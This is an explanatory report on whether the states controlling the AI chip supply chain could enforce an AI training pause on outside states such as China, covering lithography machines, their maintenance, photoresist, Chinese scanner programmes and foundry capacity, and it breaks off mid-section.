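# Could the states that control the AI chip supply chain impose a pause on states outside it?

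## What the supplier states could withhold, and what would count as success

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. Very few firms can make those chips or the machines and memory they require, and most of these firms are based in five places: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. If some governments agreed to a pause, meaning a halt to training AI models above an agreed amount of computation, the five could try to impose it on states outside the agreement by withholding these products.

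The five states acting together would form a supplier coalition. A holdout is a state outside the pause that the coalition tries to bind by cutting off its inputs. The coalition's power would come from controlling chokepoints, the steps in chip production that few firms can perform and newcomers cannot quickly replicate.

A pause would be hardest to impose on China. Most countries own few AI chips and make none, but China has frontier developers, a stock of foreign chips and a domestic industry that already produces some AI processors. A cut-off that would end large-scale training in most countries might only slow it in China.

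### One chip, from design to data centre

American companies design most AI chips, and Nvidia alone accounts for the vast majority, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks.

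The design goes to a factory, which prints it on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, lists Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and Siltronic of Germany as the important wafer makers. Japanese firms also dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the pattern forms.

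Lithography prints the pattern. A machine projects an image of the circuit onto the coated wafer, other machines etch away or add material where the light fell, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer. The finest layers call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the Dutch firm ASML as the world's only provider of EUV systems. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss, in Germany. An older method, immersion lithography, passes deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through water. It can also make advanced chips if the factory exposes the same layer several times, so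 a holdout without EUV machines could still produce them.

Most AI processors are fabricated in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced ones. In late 2025 most AI chips were made with versions of its "five-nanometre" process (a label for a generation of technology, not a measurement), which probably only two or three plants could run.

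Without fast memory, a processor is often idle while data reaches it. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it.

The five states have less control over packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working part. *Pax Silica*, a study of chip geopolitics by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, places packaging and testing mainly in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico. But that list covers chips of every kind. PauseAI says the largest packager of AI chips is probably ASE, a Taiwanese firm.

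The finished chips go into servers, which are installed in data centres with their own cooling, networks and power lines. Each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Once the chips are installed, the supplier has no part in running them.

The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points along the supply chain where a single region holds over 65 percent of the world market. Not all of them are chokepoints, because a large market share gives little power if a buyer can find or build a substitute within a year or two. Some of the points are also outside the five states.

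### Measuring training runs and chips

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers, counted in FLOP. Four quantities determine it:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running time

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The unit doesn't account for memory, which also limits training, but they consider speed more important.

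A training cap is the number of FLOP above which a pause forbids a training run. The MIRI draft sets it at 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, since many of them are public and nobody can recall them.

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the cap of 10^24. They assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their top speed, and achieve half of that speed. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the cap in about twelve days, and 100,000 running for 100 days would perform roughly 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 800 times the cap.

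The cap is low enough that between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. This second trend, called algorithmic efficiency, weakens any fixed cap over time.

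### Licences and the reach of American law

Governments withhold goods through export licensing. A government lists a product, and exporters must then apply for permission to ship it to certain destinations. The government can also adopt a "presumption of denial", under which it refuses applications unless there is a special reason to approve them. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations provide this authority. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the power as broad, covering re-exports and transfers as well as first sales, and purely commercial goods as well as military ones.

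The foreign direct product rule extends this power abroad by applying American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. A company in another country may therefore need the US government's permission for a sale that takes place entirely outside the United States. Brookings, another Washington think tank, notes that the rule covers some chipmaking equipment built in other countries.

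The MIT Center for International Studies concludes that the United States cannot substantially slow China without the cooperation of the allies that make memory chips and manufacturing equipment. Licence requirements are also easy to undo. In 2025 the United States imposed one on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and later reversed it. A pause would need controls that stay in place in several countries at once, even as their politics change. By January 2026, four of the five supplier states belonged to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supply chains, but BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’* lists Taiwan, which has the most important factories, only as a special guest at some discussions.

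### What denial can stop, and what it leaves running

Denial affects new supply. A coalition that refused all licences could end the sale of AI chips to a holdout, along with the memory and machines it would need to make its own. It could also withhold the spare parts and visiting engineers that keep installed machines working. Under the MIRI draft, outsiders might still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor how the chips were used, but the coalition could ban that too.

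Services that run on the supplier's own computers can stop within a day. Brookings reports that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Nobody can do the same to a chip in a foreign data centre. An H100 with electricity and cooling will run without Nvidia's consent. Engineers are working on chips that report their location or block unauthorised work, but Scher and colleagues consider these methods immature and easy to evade, for example by not installing the update. With present technology, inspectors have to know where a chip is and get physical access to it, which a holdout state is unlikely to allow.

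Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still matter even if new ones quickly reduce them to a small share of the world's computing power, because a training run depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

Time does help the coalition a little. Chips fail with use and fall behind newer models, so MIRI, in a November 2025 post on states outside its proposed agreement, expects those states' stocks to dwindle. The effect is slow, because an AI chip typically lasts a few years, and it depends on the holdout being unable to make replacements. The book supplement optimistically calls stopping the production of new AI chips "simple" and expects that rebuilding the supply chain elsewhere would take over a decade, even for an advanced country. It presents these as first-draft ideas, and the decade refers to copying the whole chain. A state willing to accept slower chips, higher costs and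 more waste could start production much sooner, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China already has.

PauseAI makes the boldest claim for a single chokepoint. ASML's EUV machines have remote kill-switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, and PauseAI infers that in some important ways "the Pause button is already built". Disabling those machines would halt most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. But by PauseAI's own account, export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, from buying EUV machines. The switches are therefore in the factories of the coalition and its customers, and using them would not stop Chinese production on older equipment or chips already in use. PauseAI does not expect any one country to carry out a pause and calls for an international agreement.

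### Proposals that count on China

The MIRI draft contains the most detailed plan for using the supply chain in this way. Members would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites within 120 days, and inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to those sites. Members would refuse by default to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. Chips would move fairly freely between members, but the governing council would have to approve each transfer of equipment, because a state might otherwise join, build up an industry and leave. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

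The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto, so MIRI's coalition differs from a coalition of suppliers. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed coalition to the defensive alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Taiwan's status makes formal membership awkward, but it could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

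If China joined the coalition, supply chain controls could largely enforce a pause on other states. According to the November 2025 post, a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would make it "virtually impossible" for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Nobody at MIRI makes that claim about a coalition without China. Scher and colleagues say that any viable agreement needs both the United States and China, and they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into a unilateral American pause.

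Barnett (2026), also at MIRI, starts from the same plan in *The Closing Window* and identifies fifteen ways governments might lose the ability to carry it out. In some, hardware spreads too widely to track, or training becomes so efficient that small, hidden clusters suffice. In others, a dangerous model already exists, or politics rules out restraint. Several are nearly irreversible. Algorithmic discoveries cannot be taken back, and a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can afterwards run on a few. Once such a model has spread, withholding chips can no longer contain it. Barnett finds no reliable warning sign before the point of no return, and so recommends acting early.

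Barnett calls the narrow supply chain a "governance asset" to preserve. New chips come from few factories, so Barnett considers them far easier to track than chips already sold, and argues that governments should let chipmaking equipment go only to places likely to accept future inspection. Yet Barnett also holds that restraint "must be global and internationally verifiable". Economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refuse, but the scheme fails if those states hold enough untracked hardware. Like the MIRI draft, Barnett's argument supports controlling the chokepoints now to prepare for a pause that China joins. Neither work claims that the same chokepoints could hold China to a pause it rejects.

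### Three tests of success

Experience with export controls is a poor guide to that question, because controls that achieve their current purpose could be much too weak for a pause. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American policy as aiming to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time to advance its own. A delay serves that purpose, even with some smuggling and some Chinese production, as long as the United States keeps its lead. Under a pause, developers in the states imposing it would have stopped too, so a two-year delay would mean that the holdout catches up in two years and then moves ahead.

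The strictest test is whether denial prevents the holdout from completing any training run above the cap. The result depends heavily on where the cap is set. A thousand H100s can complete a 10^24 FLOP run in two weeks, so cutting off new supply could not enforce a cap at that level on a state that already owns many thousands of them. Denial has a better chance of enforcing a cap closer to the largest runs, which occupy a hundred thousand chips or more for months, but a cap that high would allow everyone to train larger models.

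A hardware freeze is a more modest aim. The holdout keeps what it has, but its total computing power stops growing. In H100-equivalents, the change over a year is

domestic production + leakage − chips retired

where leakage means chips or computing that reach the holdout despite the controls, through smuggling, front companies or rental abroad. The freeze holds if the sum is zero or less. It would not freeze capability. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, an unchanged stock of chips could after three years do what would have taken 27 times as many at the start, provided that the holdout kept up with the research.

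The remaining test is whether the holdout agrees to join the pause and accept inspection because the disadvantages of staying outside have become too great. Denial could pass this test while failing the other two, if the prospect of falling behind, or an offer of chips in return for compliance, changed the government's mind. It could also stop all growth in the holdout's hardware without winning its agreement. Of the three tests, this one has the least evidence. The essay *Challenges to Chokepoints* observes that nobody has tested empirically how far middle powers can use control of a chokepoint to influence the decisions of leading ones. The American controls on China add little evidence, since Washington designed them to keep a lead and not to obtain Beijing's consent to a pause.

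## Lithography machines and their upkeep

Whether a holdout's computing power keeps growing after a cut-off depends largely on what its own factories can make. Chinese factories rely on foreign machines for lithography more than for any other step, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* describes lithography as the country's most persistent bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. A coalition could refuse to sell China new lithography machines, which would limit how far Chinese output can grow. It could also stop servicing the machines already there, by withholding engineers, spare parts and software, and this could make output fall.

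### How the machines print

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. Its optics shrink the image of the pattern and project it onto the wafer. Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, explains that the factory develops the exposed photoresist before etching.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. For evenly spaced lines, the narrowest width that one exposure can print is

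width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. The factor k covers the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The water between the lens and the wafer allows an aperture of 1.35, which no lens could reach in air, so the resolution limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lowers the limit to about 10 nanometres, even though most EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33.

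### What an EUV machine needs

ASML makes EUV light by firing a laser from the German firm Trumpf at droplets of molten tin. The droplets fly through a vacuum chamber at a rate of 50,000 a second, and the laser hits each one twice. Hardwareluxx's *Lichtquelle zur Chipfertigung* describes how the first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc and the second heats it into plasma, which gives off the light. The process turns tens of thousands of watts of laser power into a few hundred watts of EUV light.

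Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs about a third of the light that reaches it, so the source must be very powerful. The mirrors must also be very smooth. According to Hardwareluxx, the one-metre collector mirror that Zeiss developed for ASML's newest machines must be no rougher than 20 picometres, a fraction of the width of an atom.

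Control systems have to time the laser to each droplet, keep tin debris away from the mask and wafer, and move the mask and wafer in step to within a few nanometres. A change to one system forces changes to the others. To raise its light source's power to 1,000 watts, ASML needs a new droplet generator, debris collector, projection optics and stages (the moving tables that hold the mask and wafer), and the industry needs new photoresists, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*. Each machine has hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers, according to Soha's Vietnamese-language article *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

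Even ASML needed 12 years to get from demonstration machines in 2007 to the first commercial electronics with EUV-printed chips in 2019 (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

### Repeated exposure as a substitute

A factory without EUV machines can make finer patterns by multipatterning, which divides a layer between several exposures. In the simplest version, the factory prints and etches every second line, then prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another version, it starts with widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the lines themselves. This leaves two narrow walls of film where each line was, and the walls serve as the pattern.

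The extra steps take time and create more chances for error. The lowest and finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip need roughly 19 masks without EUV, against about 10 with it, according to a comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. In December 2026 Hindustan Times reported an industry estimate that the approach gives a yield (the share of chips that work) of about 40 percent, where 80 percent is usual. With about twice the exposures and half the yield, those layers would need nearly four times as much scanner time per working chip. This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different sources and may describe different chips.

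Most of the difficulty lies in overlay, the accuracy with which one exposure lines up with another. An error of a few nanometres can break a connection and ruin the chip. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* says factories can measure the alignment more often, or strip and re-expose misaligned wafers. Both remedies take up machine time. Overlay also makes it hard to mix brands. Nikon's immersion scanners can compete with ASML's when used alone, but they don't align well with the ASML machines that already fill a production line.

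SMIC has nevertheless taken multipatterning further than the controls were meant to allow. It makes Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor, with a 5-nanometre-class process and no EUV, though the analysis firm TechInsights found considerable problems with yield. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) regard multipatterning as uneconomic and hard to scale, increasingly so at 5 nanometres and below.

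Cost would matter less to a holdout during a pause than in a competitive market, because foreign competitors could no longer sell it AI chips and its government could pay for the wasted wafers. According to a report summarised by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, multipatterning at scale could give China enough chips to advance its AI and narrow the gap in computing power. The number of chips would then depend on how many scanners China has and how long they keep running.

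### The machines already in China

Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's chip factories hold 340 or more DUV machines, and that this fleet has more than doubled since the end of 2023. The most detailed count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington group that wants a complete ban on selling immersion machines to China. CTS counts 343 immersion scanners that Chinese chipmakers imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 are of one model, the NXT:1980i, which is accurate enough for 7-nanometre chips. Another 28 are newer and more precise.

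CTS estimates that China bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in total. Subtracting these from 343 leaves 164 or slightly fewer at the end of 2023, which matches the "more than double" in Hindustan Times. The two figures therefore probably come from the same estimate and don't confirm each other. Tom's Hardware could not reconstruct the yearly purchases from ASML's accounts, but considers the total plausible. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so China would have bought about 70 percent of them. It is unclear how many of the scanners are running.

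The coalition has not yet stopped all sales of new DUV machines to China. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the more precise models in September 2023 and for the NXT:1980i a year later, but it can still approve individual sales. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, criticises controls that bar only particular Chinese companies from buying some advanced DUV equipment, since others can still buy it. China's share of ASML's system sales fell to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and rose to 23 percent in the third, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*.

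Few of these machines would be needed for AI chips. The Russian article *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026) reports a CTS estimate that a single NXT:1980i, with the right supporting equipment, could print more than 100,000 chips a year comparable to Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI processor. At that rate, ten machines could print a million. CTS has a reason to stress what the machines can do, and Tom's Hardware finds some of its estimates questionable. But even if this estimate is ten times too high, China would need only 100 of its 270 machines to print a million chips a year, and one machine would still print 10,000. Ascend chips are slower than H100s, but not by enough to make 10,000 of them harmless under a cap as low as the MIRI draft's.

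The rest of the fleet makes memory and ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and the government could reassign some of it. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC, the two leading Chinese memory companies, already hold enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore affect memory production only after that stockpile ran out, and might never limit AI processors directly.

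### Stopping service, parts and software

Scanners need regular maintenance because their lasers and optics wear out and their alignment drifts. According to ASML's *Customer support*, the company employs around 10,000 people in customer support, who use diagnostics to anticipate faults because a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on maintenance would affect machines that China has already bought.

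How quickly output would fall is much less certain than the trade press suggests. IO+ writes that Chinese factories would face "degrading yields within 12–18 months" without ASML's maintenance, but gives no source or method. The claim is also only that yields would start to fall within that time, not that production would end.

The nearest thing to an engineering source is Lithos Graphien, a pseudonymous writer with decades of experience in the industry. In *Lithography* (2024), Lithos Graphien wrote that ASML's immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part. Without parts, each machine would eventually become "an idle boat anchor", but the writer gave no date for this and expected Chinese companies to stockpile parts first. In a later article, summarised by Hardwareluxx, the same writer argues that a service ban would not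 stop production immediately, because the factories have trained staff, maintenance procedures and stocks of parts. That article also leaves open how long the factories could manage alone.

Earlier predictions have a poor record. *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) reported a Dutch plan to let the licences for maintaining ASML's best immersion machines in China expire at the end of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the affected machines might be inoperable by 2025. Lithos Graphien thought the restrictions would probably hold China at the 14-nanometre generation, but SMIC has since moved on to 5-nanometre-class chips. However, ASML never withdrew completely, so the effect of a full withdrawal on a large fleet is still untested. ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink has said that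 the company can service most of its machines in China, though not with American parts that fall under export controls.

Chinese factories already improve older ASML scanners with grey-market and reverse-engineered components, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. To help keep its scanners running, China could also hire ASML's local engineers and strip some machines to repair others. If AI processors occupy only a few dozen machines, the rest of the fleet could provide many spare parts, although stripping those machines would reduce the supply of memory and ordinary chips.

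However, multipatterning also makes the same machines more vulnerable. A scanner whose alignment has drifted by a few nanometres can still print chips for washing machines, but it will spoil a 7-nanometre processor. A service ban would therefore probably hurt advanced chips first. Factories could compensate by making AI chips on the machines in the best condition and measuring more often, but they would process fewer wafers per hour.

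The coalition could also act through software. Much of the improvement in overlay over the years came from software, and Lithos Graphien suggested in 2024 that ASML could use a remote update to make its machines in China less accurate. The writer proposed this as a compromise in which China would keep its scanners, at a lower standard, and ASML would keep its customers. A hostile update would be less dependable, because a factory that expected one could disconnect its machines beforehand. Withholding future updates would be easier, but the existing software would keep working.

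Cutting off photoresist may disrupt production faster than any of these. Factories use it up with every wafer, and it deteriorates in storage, so a stockpile of it would last less time than a stockpile of scanners. Four Japanese companies hold 72.5 percent of the market for the type that DUV machines of this class need, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese suppliers have under 1 percent of the market for the immersion version. The chairman of one of them, Xuzhou B&C, expects mass production of the most important advanced resists to take another five years. A cut-off would work only if Japan enforced it, and it would affect Chinese memory and car chips as well as AI processors.

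### Chinese immersion machines

China has started to build its own immersion scanners. In July 2026 a Reuters report, carried by the Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has taken in teams from earlier Chinese lithography firms. The company plans to make about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong. The production figures come from the news site The Information. The company's name comes from one anonymous source, who also said that the machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's.

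Five machines would be under 4 percent of ASML's yearly output of immersion scanners, and even 20 would be less than a quarter of what China bought from ASML in 2025. Analysts at JP Morgan also pointed out that making a handful of scanners is different from making ones that print thousands of wafers reliably. *Precision makes headlines productivity wins markets*, an article in the Dutch trade publication Bits&Chips, notes that Chinese sources never seem to report throughput, the number of wafers per hour. A new scanner must also align with the ASML machines around it, which Bits&Chips expects to take years of calibration.

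The Chinese machines also still depend on foreign suppliers. TrendForce (2026) reports that most parts are domestic, but some critical ones still come from Japan, and delays at local suppliers have slowed production this year. Lasers are a particular weakness, because three foreign firms make over 80 percent of those used in this class of machine. Beijing RSLaser, the Chinese contender, has a prototype, but it is meant for much older 65- and 90-nanometre tools. Every scanner also works with a coater track, which spreads, bakes and develops the resist, and Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89 percent of the market for these tracks in 2022. A cut-off that included Japan could therefore slow Chinese scanners as well as ASML's.

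Several earlier announcements produced little. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, whose engineers Aishengna absorbed, built a prototype in 2011 that never sold steadily. In 2023 a shareholder claimed that the company had a 28-nanometre machine, but the claim was retracted. In 2024 China's industry ministry promoted new DUV scanners, which the Jamestown Foundation's *MIIT Overhypes Lithography Breakthrough* puts 18 years behind ASML, based on their overlay. SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, another of Aishengna's predecessors, since September 2025, and a test by a chipmaker is better evidence than an announcement.

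The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a commercially viable Chinese scanner for 7-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038, with 2035 as the median, according to Tom's Hardware. A state cut off from foreign scanners would probably accept a worse machine. It might use slow scanners with poor overlay for the less demanding layers and save its ASML machines for the finest ones, which it could start doing long before 2035.

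### The Chinese EUV programme

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine fills almost a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but had not yet produced a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The team includes former ASML engineers and has used parts from older ASML machines. One source said that the machine's optics, from a state institute in Changchun, are still several steps behind Zeiss's in accuracy and consistency.

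A separate effort became public in October 2026, when the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair, without switching it on. The company says it produces more than 15 watts. Jacobs reports in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts* that ASML's latest production machines use 600 watts to print about 220 wafers an hour, so the Chinese source has about a fortieth of the power.

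| Year | EUV light source | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | ASML's demonstration machines | about 10 W |
| 2012 | Cymer, in early ASML machines | up to 11 W |
| 2013 | Cymer, in longer trials | about 40 W |
| 2018 | ASML, in mass production | 250 W |
| 2026 | ASML, latest production machines | 600 W |
| Before 2030, planned | ASML | 1,000 W |
| 2026 | Langdao Silex, prototype | over 15 W |

The comparison probably makes the prototype look better than it is. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, which collects the early figures in the table, presumes that Langdao Silex measured the power at the plasma. ASML measures it after the collector mirror has gathered the light, by which point much of it has been lost. The prototype's driving laser is also far weaker, at 1,000 watts compared with tens of thousands in ASML's machines. Going by the table, ASML and Cymer, now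 its subsidiary, took about six years to get from 11 watts to 250. If Langdao Silex improved at the same pace, it would have a source fit for production around 2032. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years.

South Korean specialists doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, suggests that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington and its allies that the restrictions are futile. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, adds that state-funded projects need to show results. As a comparison, Ahn says one could truthfully announce that Esol, a Korean company that develops EUV sources for inspection equipment, had made an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that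 this would mean little for commercial production.

Their doubts are consistent with the weak light source and the history of announcements, but outsiders have also underestimated the Chinese programme. In 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to generate EUV light in a working prototype, and the Shenzhen machine was doing so by the end of that year. This does not show that the remaining steps will be quick, because the optics, the stages and the reliability of the whole machine are harder for outsiders to judge than whether it generates EUV light.

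A smuggled machine might save the engineers some time. In June 2026 it emerged that American officials suspected an ASML EUV machine had reached China. According to Jacobs in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, ASML replied that it could account for all 314 machines in use and 26 retired ones, and that its systems would detect any loss of connection. The officials have published no evidence. Gilli and colleagues argue that having a machine would help China understand its parts and some of its design, but would not give it the experience of making the parts work together, the network of suppliers, or the ability to maintain the machine.

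### Etching, deposition and inspection

Lithography accounts for nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*. Most of the rest goes on machines that etch patterns, deposit thin films, implant ions and inspect the results. China has done much better with these machines than with lithography. Bernstein estimates that domestic suppliers' share of all chipmaking tools sold in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to 28 percent in 2026, and forecasts 52 percent for 2028, as Hindustan Times and Soha report.

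Those averages combine lithography, where Chinese firms are weak, with other equipment, where they are stronger. If lithography takes a quarter of Chinese spending too, and nearly all of that money goes abroad, domestic firms already supply about 37 percent of the other equipment and would supply almost 70 percent in 2028. SiCarrier, an equipment maker backed by Huawei, showed etching machines and three kinds of deposition machine at a Shanghai trade show in 2025, but no lithography scanner. *China Faces 'Critical Chokepoint' in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025) reports that a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found little Chinese progress in lithography over the preceding five years.

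Sales shares are a poor measure of quality, since a domestic machine for making washing-machine chips counts the same as one for making AI processors. Tom's Hardware considers Chinese toolmakers more than a decade behind the market leaders. Inspection and measurement tools are especially important to China because factories without EUV need extra measurements to keep their exposures aligned. The American firm KLA is the largest supplier of these tools. But restricting etching and deposition tools is becoming less effective, and by 2028 cutting off their supply might delay new factories without preventing them.

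### How many years each refusal has left

Refusing to sell EUV machines will probably work the longest. The insiders' date for a Chinese machine to print its first working chip is 2030, about four years away, and regular production would come later. ASML took twelve years to get from demonstration machines to EUV-printed chips on sale. If China took as long from its 2025 Shenzhen prototype, it would reach that point in 2037, close to the Korean experts' estimate. A team with former ASML engineers and a proven design to copy could be faster, so production might begin in the early 2030s. All these dates assume that Zeiss, Trumpf and ASML's other suppliers also refuse to sell to China. Until EUV production begins, China could still make AI chips, but the process would remain slower and more wasteful.

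If the memory makers do hold three years' worth of immersion machines, a ban on new ones at the start of 2027 would not begin to restrict their expansion until around 2030. It would stop being effective when Chinese scanners became good enough, around 2035 on the AI Futures Project's median forecast. The ban would therefore restrict the memory makers for about five years, or only two if the earliest date in the forecast is right. It may not restrict AI processor production at all, because the machines already in China could print more processors than the country is likely to need if lithography were the only limit.

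The effect of refusing upkeep is the hardest to put a date on. Suppose that ASML, its American and Japanese parts suppliers and the grey market all stopped supplying China at once, and that half of China's remaining NXT:1980i machines failed every two years, though nobody has shown that they would fail that fast. After six years, about 34 of the 270 would remain. If they stayed accurate enough for multipatterning, they could print 3.4 million AI processors a year at CTS's rate, or 340,000 at a tenth of that rate. Output could collapse much sooner if alignment drifted beyond repair within two or three years. How long the refusal would remain useful also depends on how soon China learns to make the parts. That is a smaller task than building a complete scanner, and China could manage it years before 2035.

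## Fabrication of AI processors

A holdout can order AI processors from a foreign factory or make them at home. The coalition can refuse the foreign orders. China's domestic production depends mainly on how many wafers SMIC can process with the machines it has and how many of the resulting chips work.

### What TSMC can do that others cannot

Most companies that design chips own no factory and pay another company, called a foundry, to make them. TSMC earned 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for SMIC, according to TrendForce figures in ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*. Orders for AI servers filled TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre production lines.

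TSMC is particularly skilled at making very large, very dense chips with few defects. The computing part of a processor is a die, a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, puts the largest possible die at about 850 square millimetres, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor joins two large dies. TSMC fits about 224 million transistors, the switches that do the computing, into each square millimetre of Nvidia's next processor, Rubin, compared with 113 million for SMIC's best process. TSMC also joins the dies to their memory in a single package, and plans to more than double the size of those packages between 2026 and 2028.

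Samsung and Intel can print circuits about as fine as TSMC's. Both had 2-nanometre-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those were phone and laptop processors, which are much smaller than AI processors, and Counterpoint Research reports that Samsung is still trying to raise the yield of its process. Intel is not among the ten largest foundries in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), which suggests it makes few chips for other companies. A holdout that lost access to TSMC would therefore find little spare capacity elsewhere. All three companies are also based in supplier states, so three governments could close every leading foreign foundry to it.

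### Refusing Chinese designs

McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States already prohibits Chinese companies from hiring foreign manufacturers to make their advanced AI chips. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published the analysis in December 2025 to argue against selling China better Nvidia chips.

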